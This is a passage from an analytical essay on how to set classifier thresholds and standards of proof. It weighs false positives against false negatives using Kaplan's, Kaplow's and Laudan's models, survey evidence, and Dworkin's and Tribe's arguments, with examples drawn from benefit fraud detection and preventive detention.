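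Kaplan's rule applies to each person, including someone who only just crosses the threshold, who may be far less likely to be guilty than the average person flagged. In the million-person example, raising the threshold until the false-positive rate was 0.1% gave a positive predictive value of 45%. Assuming two equal bell curves as before, someone who only just crossed that threshold would be about 7% likely to be guilty. To follow Kaplan's rule with a cost ratio of 10, the operator would have to raise the threshold further, until someone who only just crossed it was 90.9% likely to be guilty. The system would then flag about 369 guilty people and 8 innocent ones, so 98% of its flags would be right.

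### Capping false positives

An agency that doesn't want to put numbers on D1 and D2 can instead choose the highest false-positive rate it will accept and catch as many guilty people as it can without exceeding that rate. This is called Neyman–Pearson classification, after the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who developed the approach for testing scientific hypotheses.

Hypothesis tests usually cap the rate of false positives at 5%, which *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) calls a longstanding convention. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) also gives 5% as an example of a typical cap for classifiers. In the million-person example, a 5% cap would allow 49,950 false flags. Even if the system caught all 1,000 guilty people, only 2% of its flags would be right.

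The Neyman–Pearson lemma, stated in *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* (2011), shows that the best way to use a permitted false-positive rate is to flag people in order of their likelihood ratios, highest first, until the system reaches the cap. Kaplan's rule for minimizing expected loss flags people in the same order but stops when the next person's likelihood ratio is too low to justify acting. Every cap therefore implies a cost ratio, even if the agency has never discussed one.

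In the million-person example, with a cap of 1%, the last person flagged has a likelihood ratio of about 3.9 and is only 0.4% likely to be guilty. Acting against that person makes sense only if missing a guilty person is about 260 times as bad as flagging an innocent one. Where 1 person in 10 is guilty, the same cap on the same system implies that a miss is only about 2.3 times as bad. An agency that reuses a cap in a population with a different share of guilty people therefore changes how it weighs the two mistakes, probably without noticing.

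On the other hand, a cap guarantees, as Kaplan's rule does not, that an innocent person's chance of being flagged stays below a set level however many people around them are guilty. Under Kaplan's rule, with the ratio of harms fixed at 10, an innocent person would be about 100 times more likely to be flagged in the population where 1 in 10 is guilty than in the one where 1 in 1,000 is, though the risk would still be under 0.1%. Whether innocent people can reasonably object to this depends partly on whether minimizing total harm is enough.

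*Imbalanced classification* (2020) warns that if an operator adjusts a system until its false-positive rate on test data equals the cap, the true rate may well be higher. One solution is to leave a safety margin based on the scores of people known to be innocent. If the operator sets the threshold at the highest score among 59 such people, there is about a 95% chance that the true false-positive rate is no more than 5%. To get the same assurance for a cap of 0.0095%, the operator would need about 31,500 such people and could not flag any of them.

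Meeting a strict cap may also mean missing many of the guilty. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) uses data from COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending, to show that capping one error rate can leave the other large. It proposes letting the classifier decline to decide some cases, which makes it possible to control both error rates among the rest. Someone must still decide the cases the classifier declines, and an agency could make its error rates look good by not counting the hard cases.

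### Predicting what someone will do

Some systems estimate whether a person will commit a crime, and courts may use the estimate to detain someone for what they might do. Jellema thinks Kaplan's approach suits these decisions better than it suits trials, because prevention already involves weighing future harms and predictions are probabilities.

Jellema tries this method on an imaginary law that lets a court send repeat violent offenders to a treatment facility for up to two years. His first set of values gives a threshold of about 10%, which he finds far too low. He had assumed that a missed offender is ten times as bad as a wrongful detention, a ratio he took from a 1977 article in which John Monahan compared three days in hospital with a killing. Two years' detention is much worse than three days, and most violent crimes are not killings, so Jellema revises the values.

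| Outcome | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Leave a harmless person free | 0 | 0 |
| Detain a dangerous person | −0.05 | −0.35 |
| Detain a harmless person | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| Leave a dangerous person free | −1 | −1 |
| Resulting threshold | About 10% | About 52% |

Jellema calls this method reflective equilibrium, which means adjusting principles and judgments until they agree. Its advantage is that critics can see the assumptions. But he had proposed a standard of around 50% before choosing any values, so the calculation shows only that 50% is consistent with some plausible values. It can't persuade someone who starts out favoring 80%, who could find plausible values to support that standard too.

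In both attempts, even a correct detention has a negative value. Some scholars treat the harm of a correct criminal conviction as zero because the offender deserves it. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson reply, in work Jellema cites, that this reasoning doesn't apply to preventive detention. A person detained for a predicted crime hasn't been found guilty of it, and loses their freedom for other people's safety. If Jellema had counted correct detentions as zero in his second attempt, the threshold would have been 41%.

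The right threshold also depends heavily on the measure and the crime it is meant to prevent. Jellema calculates that it could be as low as 9% for a few days' confinement to prevent a murder, and as high as 91% for two years' confinement to prevent an assault that leaves the victim mostly unhurt. A single cut-off for "high risk" can't be right for both. Yet experts often give the court only a category such as "high risk", so the court doesn't know what threshold it is accepting.

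Some American laws add a second standard, requiring proof beyond a reasonable doubt that a person is likely to cause harm. Fredrick Vars interprets this as 90% confidence that the true risk is above 50%. For one real risk tool, he calculated that meeting this standard would require a predicted risk of at least 65%. Christopher Slobogin objects that such wording can make a low standard sound high. The extra margin is also hard to justify using Kaplan's rule alone, because the true risk may be higher than the estimate as well as lower. The margin makes more sense if the state owes people good evidence before it detains them, whatever the expected harms.

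### When the threshold changes how people behave

In Kaplan's rule, the numbers of guilty and innocent people are fixed. Kaplow accepts this for decisions that only control what happens next, such as whether to license a nuclear power plant. But penalties also influence what people choose to do. A lower threshold deters some wrongdoing but also discourages ("chills") some innocent activity by people who fear a mistaken penalty.

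In Kaplow's model, it is worth lowering the threshold as long as, for the evidence at that threshold,

likelihood ratio > (Chilled × Loss) ÷ (Deterred × Gain)

Deterred is the number of harmful acts prevented when a wrongdoer's chance of being penalized rises by a given amount, and Gain is the benefit of preventing each one. Chilled is the number of innocent acts discouraged when an innocent person's chance of being penalized rises by the same amount, and Loss is the harm from discouraging each one.

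For example, suppose a benefits agency is considering lowering its threshold for fining people. This would raise a fraudster's chance of a fine by 5 percentage points and an honest claimant's by 0.5, so the likelihood ratio is 10. Each point added to a fraudster's chance deters 40 frauds, saving £1,000 each, while each point added to an honest claimant's chance puts 100 eligible people off claiming, and they lose £3,000 of support each. Lowering the threshold would prevent 200 frauds, saving £200,000, and put off 50 eligible people, who would lose £150,000 in total. The formula also shows that the savings exceed the losses, since 10 is more than (100 × 3,000) ÷ (40 × 1,000), or 7.5.

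The formula no longer includes the base rate, because someone deciding whether to cheat cares about how likely cheats are to be caught, and that doesn't depend on how many other people are cheating. But following the rule can mean penalizing people who are probably innocent. If 1 claimant in 100 were a fraudster, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 would make a person only 9% likely to be guilty, yet under the rule the agency in the example should still fine them. Kaplow accepts that his rule departs from the usual aim of getting each case right, because he regards accuracy as a means to social welfare. Anyone who thinks that fining a person accuses them of wrongdoing has a strong reason to reject the rule.

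Kaplow's basic model also leaves out the direct social cost of penalties. An innocent person's suffering counts only if the fear of it changes what people do. That may be tolerable for small fines, but stopping a family's income does harm even if nobody else hears about it. Kaplow says that a fuller model would include these harms. He also admits that the numbers of people deterred and discouraged are hard to measure. An agency that guessed them could justify almost any threshold.

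Kaplow points out that a stricter standard of proof can increase the number of wrongful convictions. When people feel safer from mistaken penalties, more of them may take up innocent activities that look suspicious. The total number of mistaken penalties can then rise, even though each person engaged in those activities faces a lower risk.

Kaplow treats the decision to open an investigation separately, because an investigation costs money and burdens the person investigated, even if it clears them. Both vary from case to case, so the case with the strongest evidence isn't always the one most worth investigating. In one of his examples, a case with a likelihood ratio of 2.1 is worth pursuing because its threshold is only 1.8, while another with a ratio of 3.7 is not, because it would be expensive to investigate and its threshold is 5.6. An agency that can check a claimant's payroll records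 cheaply and without troubling them can therefore justify investigating much weaker matches than one whose first step is to stop the payments.

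## How much worse is a false positive than a false negative?

Kaplan's rule needs a cost ratio, and lawyers who want one usually start with the ten in Blackstone's 1769 maxim. Other writers chose different numbers. The English judge Matthew Hale wrote in the seventeenth century that it was better for five guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to die. Two centuries earlier, John Fortescue had said twenty. Benjamin Franklin preferred a hundred, and the medieval philosopher Maimonides a thousand.

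If these numbers are ratios of harms, and correct verdicts count as zero, a court must be 83% sure of guilt to convict under Hale's five, 91% under Blackstone's ten and 99% under Franklin's hundred. Probably none of these writers had a calculation in mind. Johnson (2016), in *Benefits of Error in Criminal Justice*, points out that nobody wants courts to acquit exactly ten guilty defendants for every innocent one they convict, and that people quote the maxim to express a general preference. But an agency with a classifier can't set a threshold from a general preference. Using Hale's ratio, it would act against someone who is 90% likely to be guilty, but using Franklin's it would not.

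### Why might convicting the innocent be worse?

When Blackstone wrote, death was the only penalty for many crimes. Epps (2015), in *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice*, thinks this explains much of the early appeal of Blackstone's maxim but cannot justify it today. The usual modern argument is that a wrongful conviction does more harm than a wrongful acquittal. Findley (2018), in *Reducing Error in the Criminal Justice System*, describes wrongly convicted people who lose their savings, jobs, friends and good name, and then struggle for the rest of their lives to find work or housing. He suspects most people would rather be the victim of any crime except the most serious than go to prison for something they had not done.

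The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Beyond Protecting the Innocent* notes that when a court convicts the wrong person for a real crime, the culprit is still free. The same is true when a facial recognition match leads police to the wrong suspect. But when a fraud model flags an honest benefit claimant, there is normally no fraud, so the mistake doesn't let anyone escape.

Some lawyers think the state is more responsible for harm it inflicts than for harm it fails to prevent. The reformer Samuel Romilly said that when the guilty escape, the law has merely failed, but when it punishes the innocent it "creates the very evil it was to cure". The law professor Paul Cassell objects that modern governments have also taken on a special responsibility for protecting people from crime. Findley replies that the duty not to inflict harm comes first, as it does for doctors. This argument is about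 rights, so it could hold even if protecting the innocent led to more harm in total.

### Laudan's arithmetic

The philosopher Larry Laudan thought that lawyers worried too much about wrongful convictions and too little about the victims of wrongly acquitted criminals. In *The Elementary Epistemic Arithmetic of Criminal Justice* (2008), he proposed comparing an innocent person's risk of being convicted of a serious crime with their risk of becoming the victim of a crime committed by someone a court wrongly acquitted.

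In later work that Findley describes, Laudan estimated that people who have committed a violent crime go on to commit 1.2 more on average, so he counted a wrongful acquittal as 1.2 harms. He counted a wrongful conviction as 2.2 harms, one to the convicted person and 1.2 to the future victims of the real culprit. That makes a wrongful conviction only 1.8 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, which gives a threshold of about 65% under Kaplan's rule. Laudan wanted courts to use something like the clear and convincing standard for violent crimes, though he later limited this to defendants with previous convictions.

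Findley's main objection to this arithmetic is that it weighs every harm equally, so a shove in a bar counts the same as a murder or an innocent person's years in prison. In the data Laudan used, 94% of violent crimes were neither murder nor rape. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as an average violent crime, the comparison becomes 11.2 to 1.2, and the ratio rises to about nine, close to Blackstone's.

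Correcting another problem lowers the threshold. Kaplan's rule compares each mistake with the correct decision in the same case. Acquitting an innocent defendant doesn't put the real culprit in prison unless the police find that person. If they never do, the culprit's 1.2 further crimes happen whatever the verdict, and the wrongful conviction adds only one harm. The ratio is then 1 to 1.2, which gives a threshold of about 45%. Laudan's method can therefore support anything from less than the civil standard to roughly the criminal one, depending on assumptions that reasonable people dispute.

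In *When the ‘Not-Guilty’ Falsely Pass for Innocent*, Laudan (2015) also tried to count the mistakes, starting with the roughly 595,000 people arrested for violent crimes in the United States in 2008. Courts convicted about 360,000 of them. Another 15,000 were acquitted at trial, and prosecutors or judges dropped the cases against 217,000.

For the trials, Laudan relied on a study in which American judges called only 5% of jury trials clear cases for acquittal, and on figures from Scotland. Juries there could choose between "not guilty" and "not proven", and 71% of people acquitted of homicide received a "not proven" verdict, which Laudan took to mean that the jury thought they were probably guilty. He concluded that about three-quarters of those acquitted at trial were guilty. For the dropped cases, he used surveys of prosecutors' reasons. About 56% of cases ended for reasons that did not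 suggest innocence, such as a lack of staff, and he assumed that two-thirds of those defendants were guilty. Altogether, he estimated that 93,000 guilty people went free and that courts convicted 11,000 innocent people.

Laudan reports these results as a false-negative rate of 40% and a false-positive rate of 3%, but he divides by the number of people cleared and the number convicted, respectively. Dividing by the number of guilty and innocent people, as is usual for classifiers, gives rates of about 21% and about 7%. An innocent person who was arrested would therefore have had a 1 in 14 chance of conviction.

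Findley doubts that anyone can know these numbers. New evidence sometimes proves that a convicted person was innocent, but American courts cannot retry people after an acquittal, so almost nobody looks for proof that they were guilty. Judges' opinions are a poor substitute, since judges also believed in the guilt of many people later cleared by DNA. Laudan assumed that everyone charged was more likely than not to be guilty, but probable cause can require less. Prosecutors with weak cases often offer a lenient plea bargain instead of dropping the charges, so a high standard of proof may free fewer guilty people than Laudan thought.

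These criticisms make the figure of 93,000 wrongful acquittals unreliable, but even if the true number were half that, it would still be about four times Laudan's figure of 11,000 wrongful convictions. His concern for future victims also still applies. If 93,000 guilty people each commit an average of 1.2 more violent crimes, they commit about 112,000 in total, compared with 11,000 wrongful convictions.

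It doesn't follow that courts should convict on weaker evidence. Even by Laudan's figures, those 112,000 crimes are less than 7% of the 1.7 million violent crimes in 2008, and a lower standard would prevent only some of them. Prison may also prevent fewer crimes than he assumed. Findley cites a National Research Council review, which concluded that most studies find imprisonment has a small effect on crime. To justify a lower standard, Laudan would need to know how many crimes it would prevent for each additional innocent person convicted, which can't be calculated from totals.

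According to Findley, Laudan also wanted courts to make about two wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction, to match his ratio of harms. DeKay warned against this mistake, because the right threshold can produce almost any ratio of errors. Pardo (2025), in *Legal Epistemology and Legal Proof*, adds that no standard of proof could deliver a chosen ratio in American courts, because judges send a case to a jury when reasonable people could decide it either way. Pardo also cites Diego Dei Vecchi's objection that Laudan called reasonable doubt hopelessly vague and subjective, yet blamed it for acquittals that supposedly came from a rational assessment of the evidence.

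### Could protecting the innocent backfire?

Epps argues that even if one wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as one wrongful acquittal, a system that strongly favors acquittal may not be better for innocent people, because everyone else in the system will respond to it.

Deterrence depends on both the chance of punishment and its severity, so if courts acquit more guilty people, legislators may lengthen sentences, and innocent people who are still convicted will serve longer. More acquittals could also mean more crime, leading to more arrests and more opportunities for mistakes. If people believe that courts almost never convict the innocent, they will also treat anyone with a conviction more harshly.

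Longer sentences alone should not cancel the benefit of a higher threshold unless legislators overreact. In the million-person example, raising the threshold cut the share of guilty people flagged from 95% to 81%, and the share of innocent people flagged from 1% to 0.1%. If a flag meant prison, sentences would have to be 17% longer to give guilty people the same expected punishment as before, and an innocent person's expected punishment would still fall by 88%. Real evidence may separate the guilty from the innocent less well, but a higher threshold first spares the people with the weakest evidence against them, who are the most likely to be innocent.

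The effect on crime would also have to be large. If a stricter standard halves an innocent defendant's chance of conviction, the number of innocent defendants must more than double for total wrongful convictions to rise.

Johnson accepts that system-wide effects matter, but argues that many of the pressures Epps describes would exist anyway. John Bronsteen and Jonathan Masur cite happiness research suggesting that being convicted affects people's well-being much more than the length of their time in prison. If so, sparing some innocent people a conviction could outweigh longer sentences for others. Replying in *One Last Word on the Blackstone Principle* (2016), Epps conceded that he had not shown that the principle harms innocent defendants overall, and said it would be premature to change the law. He still maintains that we cannot work out how to design a system by comparing one mistake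 with another.

That warning applies to benefits agencies too. Managers who raise a fraud model's threshold may trust the remaining flags more and stop payments in cases where they used to ask for a document. The agency would then flag fewer honest claimants but treat those it did flag worse.

### What people say when asked

Judges and legal scholars mostly agree with Blackstone, but the American public does not seem to. *Error Aversions and Due Process* (Garrett and Mitchell, 2023) used national surveys of more than 12,000 people. The Wilson Center reports that 63% of them considered convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one equally harmful. Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents held this view. At least half gave the same answer whether the crime was rape, vehicular manslaughter or drunk driving. A sizeable minority thought wrongful acquittals were worse.

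People's answers depend heavily on the options they are given. Since 1985 the General Social Survey, an American survey, has periodically asked whether it is worse to convict an innocent person or to let a guilty one go free, without letting people call the mistakes equal. Bastian's *Aversion to Error* reports that 75% chose convicting the innocent. In 2016, 61% gave that answer to a similar question in an international survey. When Garrett and Mitchell let roughly 9,000 people answer "equally bad", 57% did, according to an earlier draft of their paper.

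These findings can both be true. For 75% to pick wrongful convictions as worse in a forced choice, more than half of the people who call the mistakes equal would have to pick them, even if the remaining 43% all did. The comparison is rough because the surveys reached different people in different years, but it suggests that many who say "equally bad" still lean towards protecting the innocent, and would not want courts to convict on 51% certainty.

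Asking people for a number doesn't settle the matter either. *What Priority The Innocent?* (Hanson, 2024) describes informal polls in which the median answer was to free about eight guilty people to save one innocent person. Another of the polls asked how far crime would have to fall to make it worth presuming people guilty until proven innocent, and the median answer was to about a twentieth of its current level.

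These attitudes affect verdicts. In a study by Garrett and Mitchell, mock jurors saw the same evidence, but 58% of those who most wanted to avoid wrongful acquittals voted to convict, compared with 25% of those who most wanted to avoid wrongful convictions. In a newer experiment, described by the Wilson Center, the defense lawyer in a mock burglary trial quoted Blackstone's maxim to the jury, but this did not make conviction-prone jurors more cautious.

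Fewer researchers have asked about mistakes made by algorithms. Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner (2021) surveyed 3,086 people in Germany about systems that predict, among other things, who will default on a loan or commit another crime. Most people underestimated how many mistakes these systems make, and were willing to accept even fewer than they had guessed. An agency can't set a threshold from a preference for fewer mistakes of both kinds, because it still has to decide which kind to reduce when it can't reduce both.

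Wernick, Söderholm, Medlar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,550 adults in Finland for *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance*. The survey covered the automated screening of passenger records, which European governments use to look for terrorists and other serious criminals. Half the sample answered about flights and half about ferries. Each person read a description of 200 passengers, of whom the system had wrongly flagged between 1 and 30 and rightly flagged between 0 and 4. They then chose whether to prioritize identifying criminals, even if this meant more false alarms, or protecting innocent passengers' privacy, even if this meant fewer alerts.

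The researchers assumed that someone who saw ten false alarms and chose security would accept more than ten, and that someone who chose privacy wanted fewer. They then used a statistical model to combine the answers and estimated that people would tolerate 26 false alarms per 200 air passengers (12.9%) and 22 per 200 ferry passengers (11.1%).

These rates are very high. Wernick and colleagues cite an estimate that a 99.9% accurate system would wrongly flag 500,000 air passengers a year in the European Union. At a rate of 12.9%, the number would be about 65 million. Nobody in the survey saw more than 30 false alarms, so the estimate for the most tolerant people depends on the model. The scenario also assumed that human reviewers would recognize every false alarm, which makes a wrong flag seem much less serious.

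The number of criminals caught made no detectable difference to the answers. People trading privacy for security should accept more false alarms when the system catches four criminals than when it catches none. Many respondents seem to have been expressing general support for security, or trust in the police, which is high in Finland. The 12.9% figure is therefore a poor guide to how they would weigh false alarms against missed criminals if they thought about it.

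### Whom do people imagine themselves to be?

People who can easily picture themselves as crime victims, but not as suspects, may underestimate the harm of a wrong flag. Some evidence suggests that personal circumstances matter. Givati (2019), in *Preferences for Criminal Justice Error Types*, found in American data that gender, race, education, ideology and concern about crime all influenced which mistake people thought worse, and confirmed the findings with data from 22 countries. In Finland, women accepted 29% more false alarms than men. Only 2% of the Finnish respondents described themselves as members of an ethnic group that faces discrimination. Even a sample that accurately represents the whole population can contain few of the people with most reason to fear a wrong flag.

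Garrett and Mitchell found that people who considered the two mistakes equally bad tended to be more afraid both of becoming a victim and of being falsely accused, which suggests that fear of crime doesn't simply push people towards punishment.

The same people may also weigh the two errors differently once the errors have happened. Rude and Shaddy (2024), in *People Endorse Harsher Policies in Principle Than in Practice*, gave 917 Americans scenarios such as an insurer that charges unsafe drivers more but mistakenly surcharges some safe drivers and misses some unsafe ones. When the policy was still being planned and participants could prevent only one of these mistakes, 47% chose to protect people who did not deserve the penalty. The share was 87% when the mistakes had already happened and participants could fix only one.

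Rewards such as discounts for safe drivers produced a similar result. The share who chose to help deserving people rose from 43% before the mistakes to 86% afterwards. Rude and Shaddy suggest that people more easily imagine themselves as the deserving person, especially once the harm is real. A government will therefore tend to hear harsher views if it consults the public while planning a fraud detector than if it asks what to put right after the detector has cut off honest families. Neither answer is obviously the public's true opinion, though people giving the second have the harm clearly in mind.

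Another way to reduce self-interest is to ask people to choose rules as if they didn't know who they would turn out to be. Philosophers call this choosing behind a veil of ignorance. The American Judges Association's *Better to Let a Guilty Man Go Free?* (2015) describes a study in which Nicholas Scurich used this idea to examine people's preferences about criminal justice. He notes that jurists have historically thought wrongful convictions worse than wrongful acquittals, while college students seem largely indifferent between the two.

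The veil of ignorance makes the question fairer but no easier, because people behind it still need to know how likely they are to become a suspect or a victim, and how a different threshold would change those chances. On Laudan's figures, they would be about ten times as likely to suffer a crime by someone wrongly cleared as to be wrongly convicted. If Findley is right, nobody knows the real figure. Survey respondents also can't forget who they are when asked to.

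A majority of survey respondents can't establish how many times worse one mistake is than another. Surveys would be more useful for finding out how bad each harm is. Families who lost a benefit by mistake can say how long they went without money and what they gave up, and crime victims can describe what happened to them. Someone with the authority to decide would still have to weigh those harms against each other.

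### The ratio depends on what happens next

Even if everyone agreed on a ratio for criminal trials, it would not fit other decisions. If a scan suggests cancer, the next step may be a biopsy, which is unpleasant and carries a small risk, but missing a cancer can be fatal. A patient who thinks a missed cancer is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy should have the biopsy if the chance of cancer is above 1 in 51, or about 2%. The same patient should want much stronger evidence before agreeing to have an organ removed, because that is much more harmful than a biopsy.

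Benefit fraud can also justify a low threshold if the response is mild. The average Universal Credit advance in 2024–25 was about £570, and a wrong flag usually delayed an honest claimant by a day. Suppose a day's delay does £30 of harm and the official who checks the request is always right. Missing a fraud is then 19 times as bad as a wrong flag, and checking is worthwhile when the chance of fraud is above 5%, ignoring the official's time.

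If the official refuses the request, an honest claimant may have nothing to live on until the first regular payment. That could easily be worse than the government losing £570. If it is three times as bad, the official should be 75% sure before refusing, even though the possible loss to fraud is the same.

Jellema's thresholds for preventive detention ranged from 9% to 91%, depending on the crime and the measure. The higher thresholds rule out acting on weak evidence, even though a missed violent offender may kill someone. If correct decisions count as neither good nor bad, the thresholds imply that a false positive is between about a tenth as bad and about ten times as bad as a false negative. The table lists these ratios with the examples above, whose values are only illustrative.

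| Decision | Harm if the person is missed | Harm if the flag is wrong | Cost ratio | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy after a scan | Late treatment, perhaps death | An unnecessary biopsy | 1/50 | 2% |
| Check a benefit advance | £570 lost | A day's delay | 1/19 | 5% |
| Refuse a benefit advance | £570 lost | No money until the first payment | 3 | 75% |
| Detain someone for a few days | A murder | A few days' confinement | About 1/10 | 9% |
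| Detain someone for two years | An assault with little injury | Two years' confinement | About 10 | 91% |

The two errors can also harm different people. A cancer patient bears the harm of both and can decide which risk to take. But the cost of a missed fraud is spread across all taxpayers, while a wrongful refusal falls on one claimant who may have no savings. When a court frees a dangerous person, nobody can identify the victim in advance, whereas the person it wrongly detains is already before the court. Anyone who sets a threshold only by how much worse one error is than the other ignores who suffers each.

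## Is it enough to minimise the total harm of mistakes?

Pi and colleagues propose defining reasonable doubt as the standard of proof that minimizes the total harm expected from false convictions and false acquittals. A benefits agency that followed Kaplan's rule would set its fraud threshold by adding up harms in the same way. In a sum like this, enough small savings for other people can always outweigh a serious harm to one person.

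Many lawyers and philosophers think that people have claims that can't be settled by adding up harms. Ross considers an extreme case in which crime is so dangerous that imprisoning people on reasonable suspicion, which now justifies only a police search, might minimise total harm. He thinks this would sacrifice individuals for the collective good, and that there is a moral limit to how far a state can weaken its safeguards for the innocent.

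### What judging by averages assumes

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared the predictions of clinicians with those of simple statistical rules, on questions such as who would break parole. The rules were rarely worse and often better. A later review of 136 such comparisons found the rules clearly ahead in 46%, roughly level in 48% and clearly behind in fewer than 6%. In *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Recht (2025) argues that this result follows almost by definition from how researchers make the comparison. They give both sides the same data, allow only a few possible answers, and compare average results.

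Among people whose records look identical to the system, some share *q* are guilty. The rule that minimises the harm done by mistakes is Kaplan's, which is to act against the whole group when *q* is above his threshold. Recht shows that for any way of scoring individual predictions, the best prediction for such a group depends only on *q* and the scoring rule. He calls this "metrical determinism" because the choice of measure determines the best procedure.

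Suppose 100 claimants have identical records, 92 of them are fraudsters, and the threshold for acting is 90.9%. The best rule on average is to act against all 100. One of the eight honest claimants may have a letter at home that explains their record, but the system doesn't have it. In a similar example from Meehl, a table gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema on a Friday, but he has just broken his leg. Meehl accepted that a clinician might notice the broken leg, but he insisted on counting how often clinicians are right when they claim to have spotted an exception.

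That demand is fair, since an official who follows hunches may make more mistakes than one who follows the table. But it also means judging the official by averages, and Recht points out that people care more about how a decision affects them than about the average.

Scoring by averages can count one kind of mistake as many times worse than the other, but it assumes that one person's gain can make up for another's loss. Kaplan's version also assumes that only the four outcomes matter, however the decision was reached. Laurence Tribe objected to this in 1971. Few people would say that a court that mistakenly convicts an innocent man after a fair trial is as bad as a mob that lynches him, although both have acted against an innocent person.

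### Why ten to one needs more than a comparison of harms

In a joint 1990 article, Jeffrey Reiman defended Blackstone's maxim and Ernest van den Haag argued against it. *Can the reasonable doubt standard be justified?* (Picinali, 2018) presents an imaginary debate that draws on their dispute and later ones. One speaker is a consequentialist, who judges actions only by their results. This speaker cites Laudan's estimate that each wrongful acquittal for a violent crime allows more than 36 further crimes, about seven of them violent. If one wrongful conviction is as bad as ten wrongful acquittals, it must then be as bad as about seventy violent crimes, which the speaker finds absurd.

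Critics have attacked that estimate. If we use Laudan's other figure of 1.2 further violent crimes, the seventy falls to twelve. Some people might accept twelve, but if the maxim rests only on harms, an innocent defendant's protection shrinks whenever the reoffending rate rises, which the defendant can't control.

Reiman's defence limits which harms count. According to Picinali, he would compare only the "direct relative impact" of the two mistakes and leave out wider consequences, such as crimes that an acquitted person commits later. Justifying that exclusion requires a moral argument about what courts are for, because more careful measurement of harms can't justify it alone.

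Reiman also appeals to a social contract, the idea that a state's authority rests on an implied agreement with its citizens. On this view, the state owes them protection from wrongful conviction. Picinali's consequentialist replies that the state must also owe them protection from crime, since people would otherwise have little reason to accept its authority.

Another speaker relies on the distinction between inflicting harm and failing to prevent it, arguing in part that refraining from harm is usually less burdensome than preventing it. The consequentialist doubts that this applies to a state. Fair trials and crime prevention both need large institutions, and the state has already caught the guilty defendant, so it only has to imprison them to stop them from reoffending. The other speaker eventually concedes that the distinction can't justify a standard as high as proof beyond a reasonable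 doubt.

Picinali's solution is that respect for defendants requires a high standard of proof, while lowering that standard is only one way to convict more of the guilty, and better forensic science is another. By the same reasoning, an agency that wants to catch more fraud should try a better model or an extra check before it lowers its threshold. The argument is weaker when no better evidence is available at a reasonable price, because the agency then has to choose between missing fraud and flagging innocent people.

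### Bare harm and moral harm

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1985), in *A Matter of Principle*, asks whether innocent people's right not to be convicted gives every defendant a right to the most accurate trial possible. Juries of 25 might make slightly fewer mistakes than juries of 12, but they would cost much more. If larger juries do make fewer mistakes, a country that keeps juries of 12 convicts some innocent people to save money.

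In "Principle, Policy, Procedure", Dworkin imagines a society that never convicts anyone its officials know to be innocent, even when a conviction would be useful, but chooses its trial procedures by ordinary cost-benefit analysis. He finds this morally inconsistent, and distinguishes two kinds of harm to explain why. Bare harm is the pain, lost freedom and ruined plans that a punishment causes, whether or not the person is guilty. Moral harm is the further injury of being punished unjustly. If a country wrongly executes someone old and very ill for treason, the bare harm may be small, but the moral harm is great.

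Moral harm doesn't depend on anyone's feelings, so it occurs even if nobody ever discovers the mistake. A sceptic might deny that an injustice can harm someone who never learns of it. Dworkin replies that his argument works equally well if we say only that the injustice makes the world worse.

A society that refuses to frame innocent people, whatever the benefits, must believe that moral harm matters, so it can't ignore moral harm when it decides how many accidental convictions of innocent people to accept.

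Kaplan's formula can account for part of this. If the bare harm of a wrongful detention is three times the harm of missing a guilty person, the threshold is 75%. If moral harm adds another six times that harm, the ratio becomes nine and the threshold rises to 90%.

Dworkin doesn't think that moral harm outweighs everything else. If it did, a government could never spend money on better roads while the same money might make trials a little more accurate. People also risk injustice for modest gains in their own lives, for example when they sign contracts or trust friends. He concludes that nobody has a right to the most accurate procedure money can buy, but that people do have two other rights:

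1. Procedures must give moral harm its proper weight.
2. Procedures must give it a weight consistent with the rest of the community's law.

Reasonable people disagree about the proper weight, so Dworkin would normally let a legislature decide by majority vote, as long as the risk doesn't fall much more heavily on some people than on others. Once a community has settled on a weight, it must apply it consistently. Dworkin thinks the choice of twelve jurors was largely an accident of history, but that cutting the number to six in serious cases would still violate defendants' rights, because it would greatly reduce a protection that the law has long treated as central. Extra protection in some cases also can't make up for too little in others, although someone who only wanted to minimize total harm would accept that exchange.

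Dworkin extends both rights to civil cases. A driver who has to pay for an accident that someone else caused also suffers an injustice, though perhaps a smaller one. The same reasoning seems to cover people who lose a benefit they are legally entitled to. Suppose an agency's staff must hear from a claimant before they suspend a payment, but its data-matching program can suspend the same payment without this step. The agency then gives the same injustice two different weights. A claimant can point this out without proving what the right cost ratio is.

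But consistency offers little protection in a community that has always cared little about mistakes. Claimants there would have to rely on the first right and argue that the accepted weight is wrong, and reasonable people disagree about what the weight should be.

### Should anyone announce the number?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tribe's 1971 article began a long line of attacks on using probability theory in trials. Tribe was responding to a proposal that jurors use a formula to combine statistical evidence with the rest of the evidence. A juror who did so might arrive at a 95% probability of guilt. By voting to convict, the juror would be telling the defendant that a measured 1 in 20 chance of innocence was acceptable.

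Tribe wanted juries to insist on being as certain as they reasonably could. He knew they would still convict some innocent people, but he saw a great difference between a system that convicts perhaps 1 innocent defendant in 100 even though every jury tries to avoid mistakes, and one that tells juries to aim for that rate.

Tribe had a milder objection to lawmakers setting such numbers. Suppose a community chooses to convict 12 of every 1,000 innocent defendants instead of 6, so that it can convict 800 of every 1,000 guilty ones instead of 500. Tribe thought the community would then struggle to keep insisting that nobody may deliberately sacrifice innocent people for social gain. He also feared that openly choosing such numbers could make people more callous about wrongful convictions and less confident that they were safe from being wrongly convicted themselves.

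The obvious reply is that leaving a tolerance for wrongful convictions unstated does not reduce it. Every court has some tolerance because, as Picinali's consequentialist observes, a court that demanded certainty could hardly convict anyone. If a court convicts 12 of every 1,000 innocent defendants, keeping quiet about the figure spares none of them and makes the figure harder to challenge. Tribe could accept all this, because he was concerned with what a court's words express about its respect for the accused.

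A juror can vote without putting a number on reasonable doubt, but someone has to set a classifier's threshold before it can flag anyone. The operator can also estimate the number of false positives in advance, as HMRC did before its 2025 rollout.
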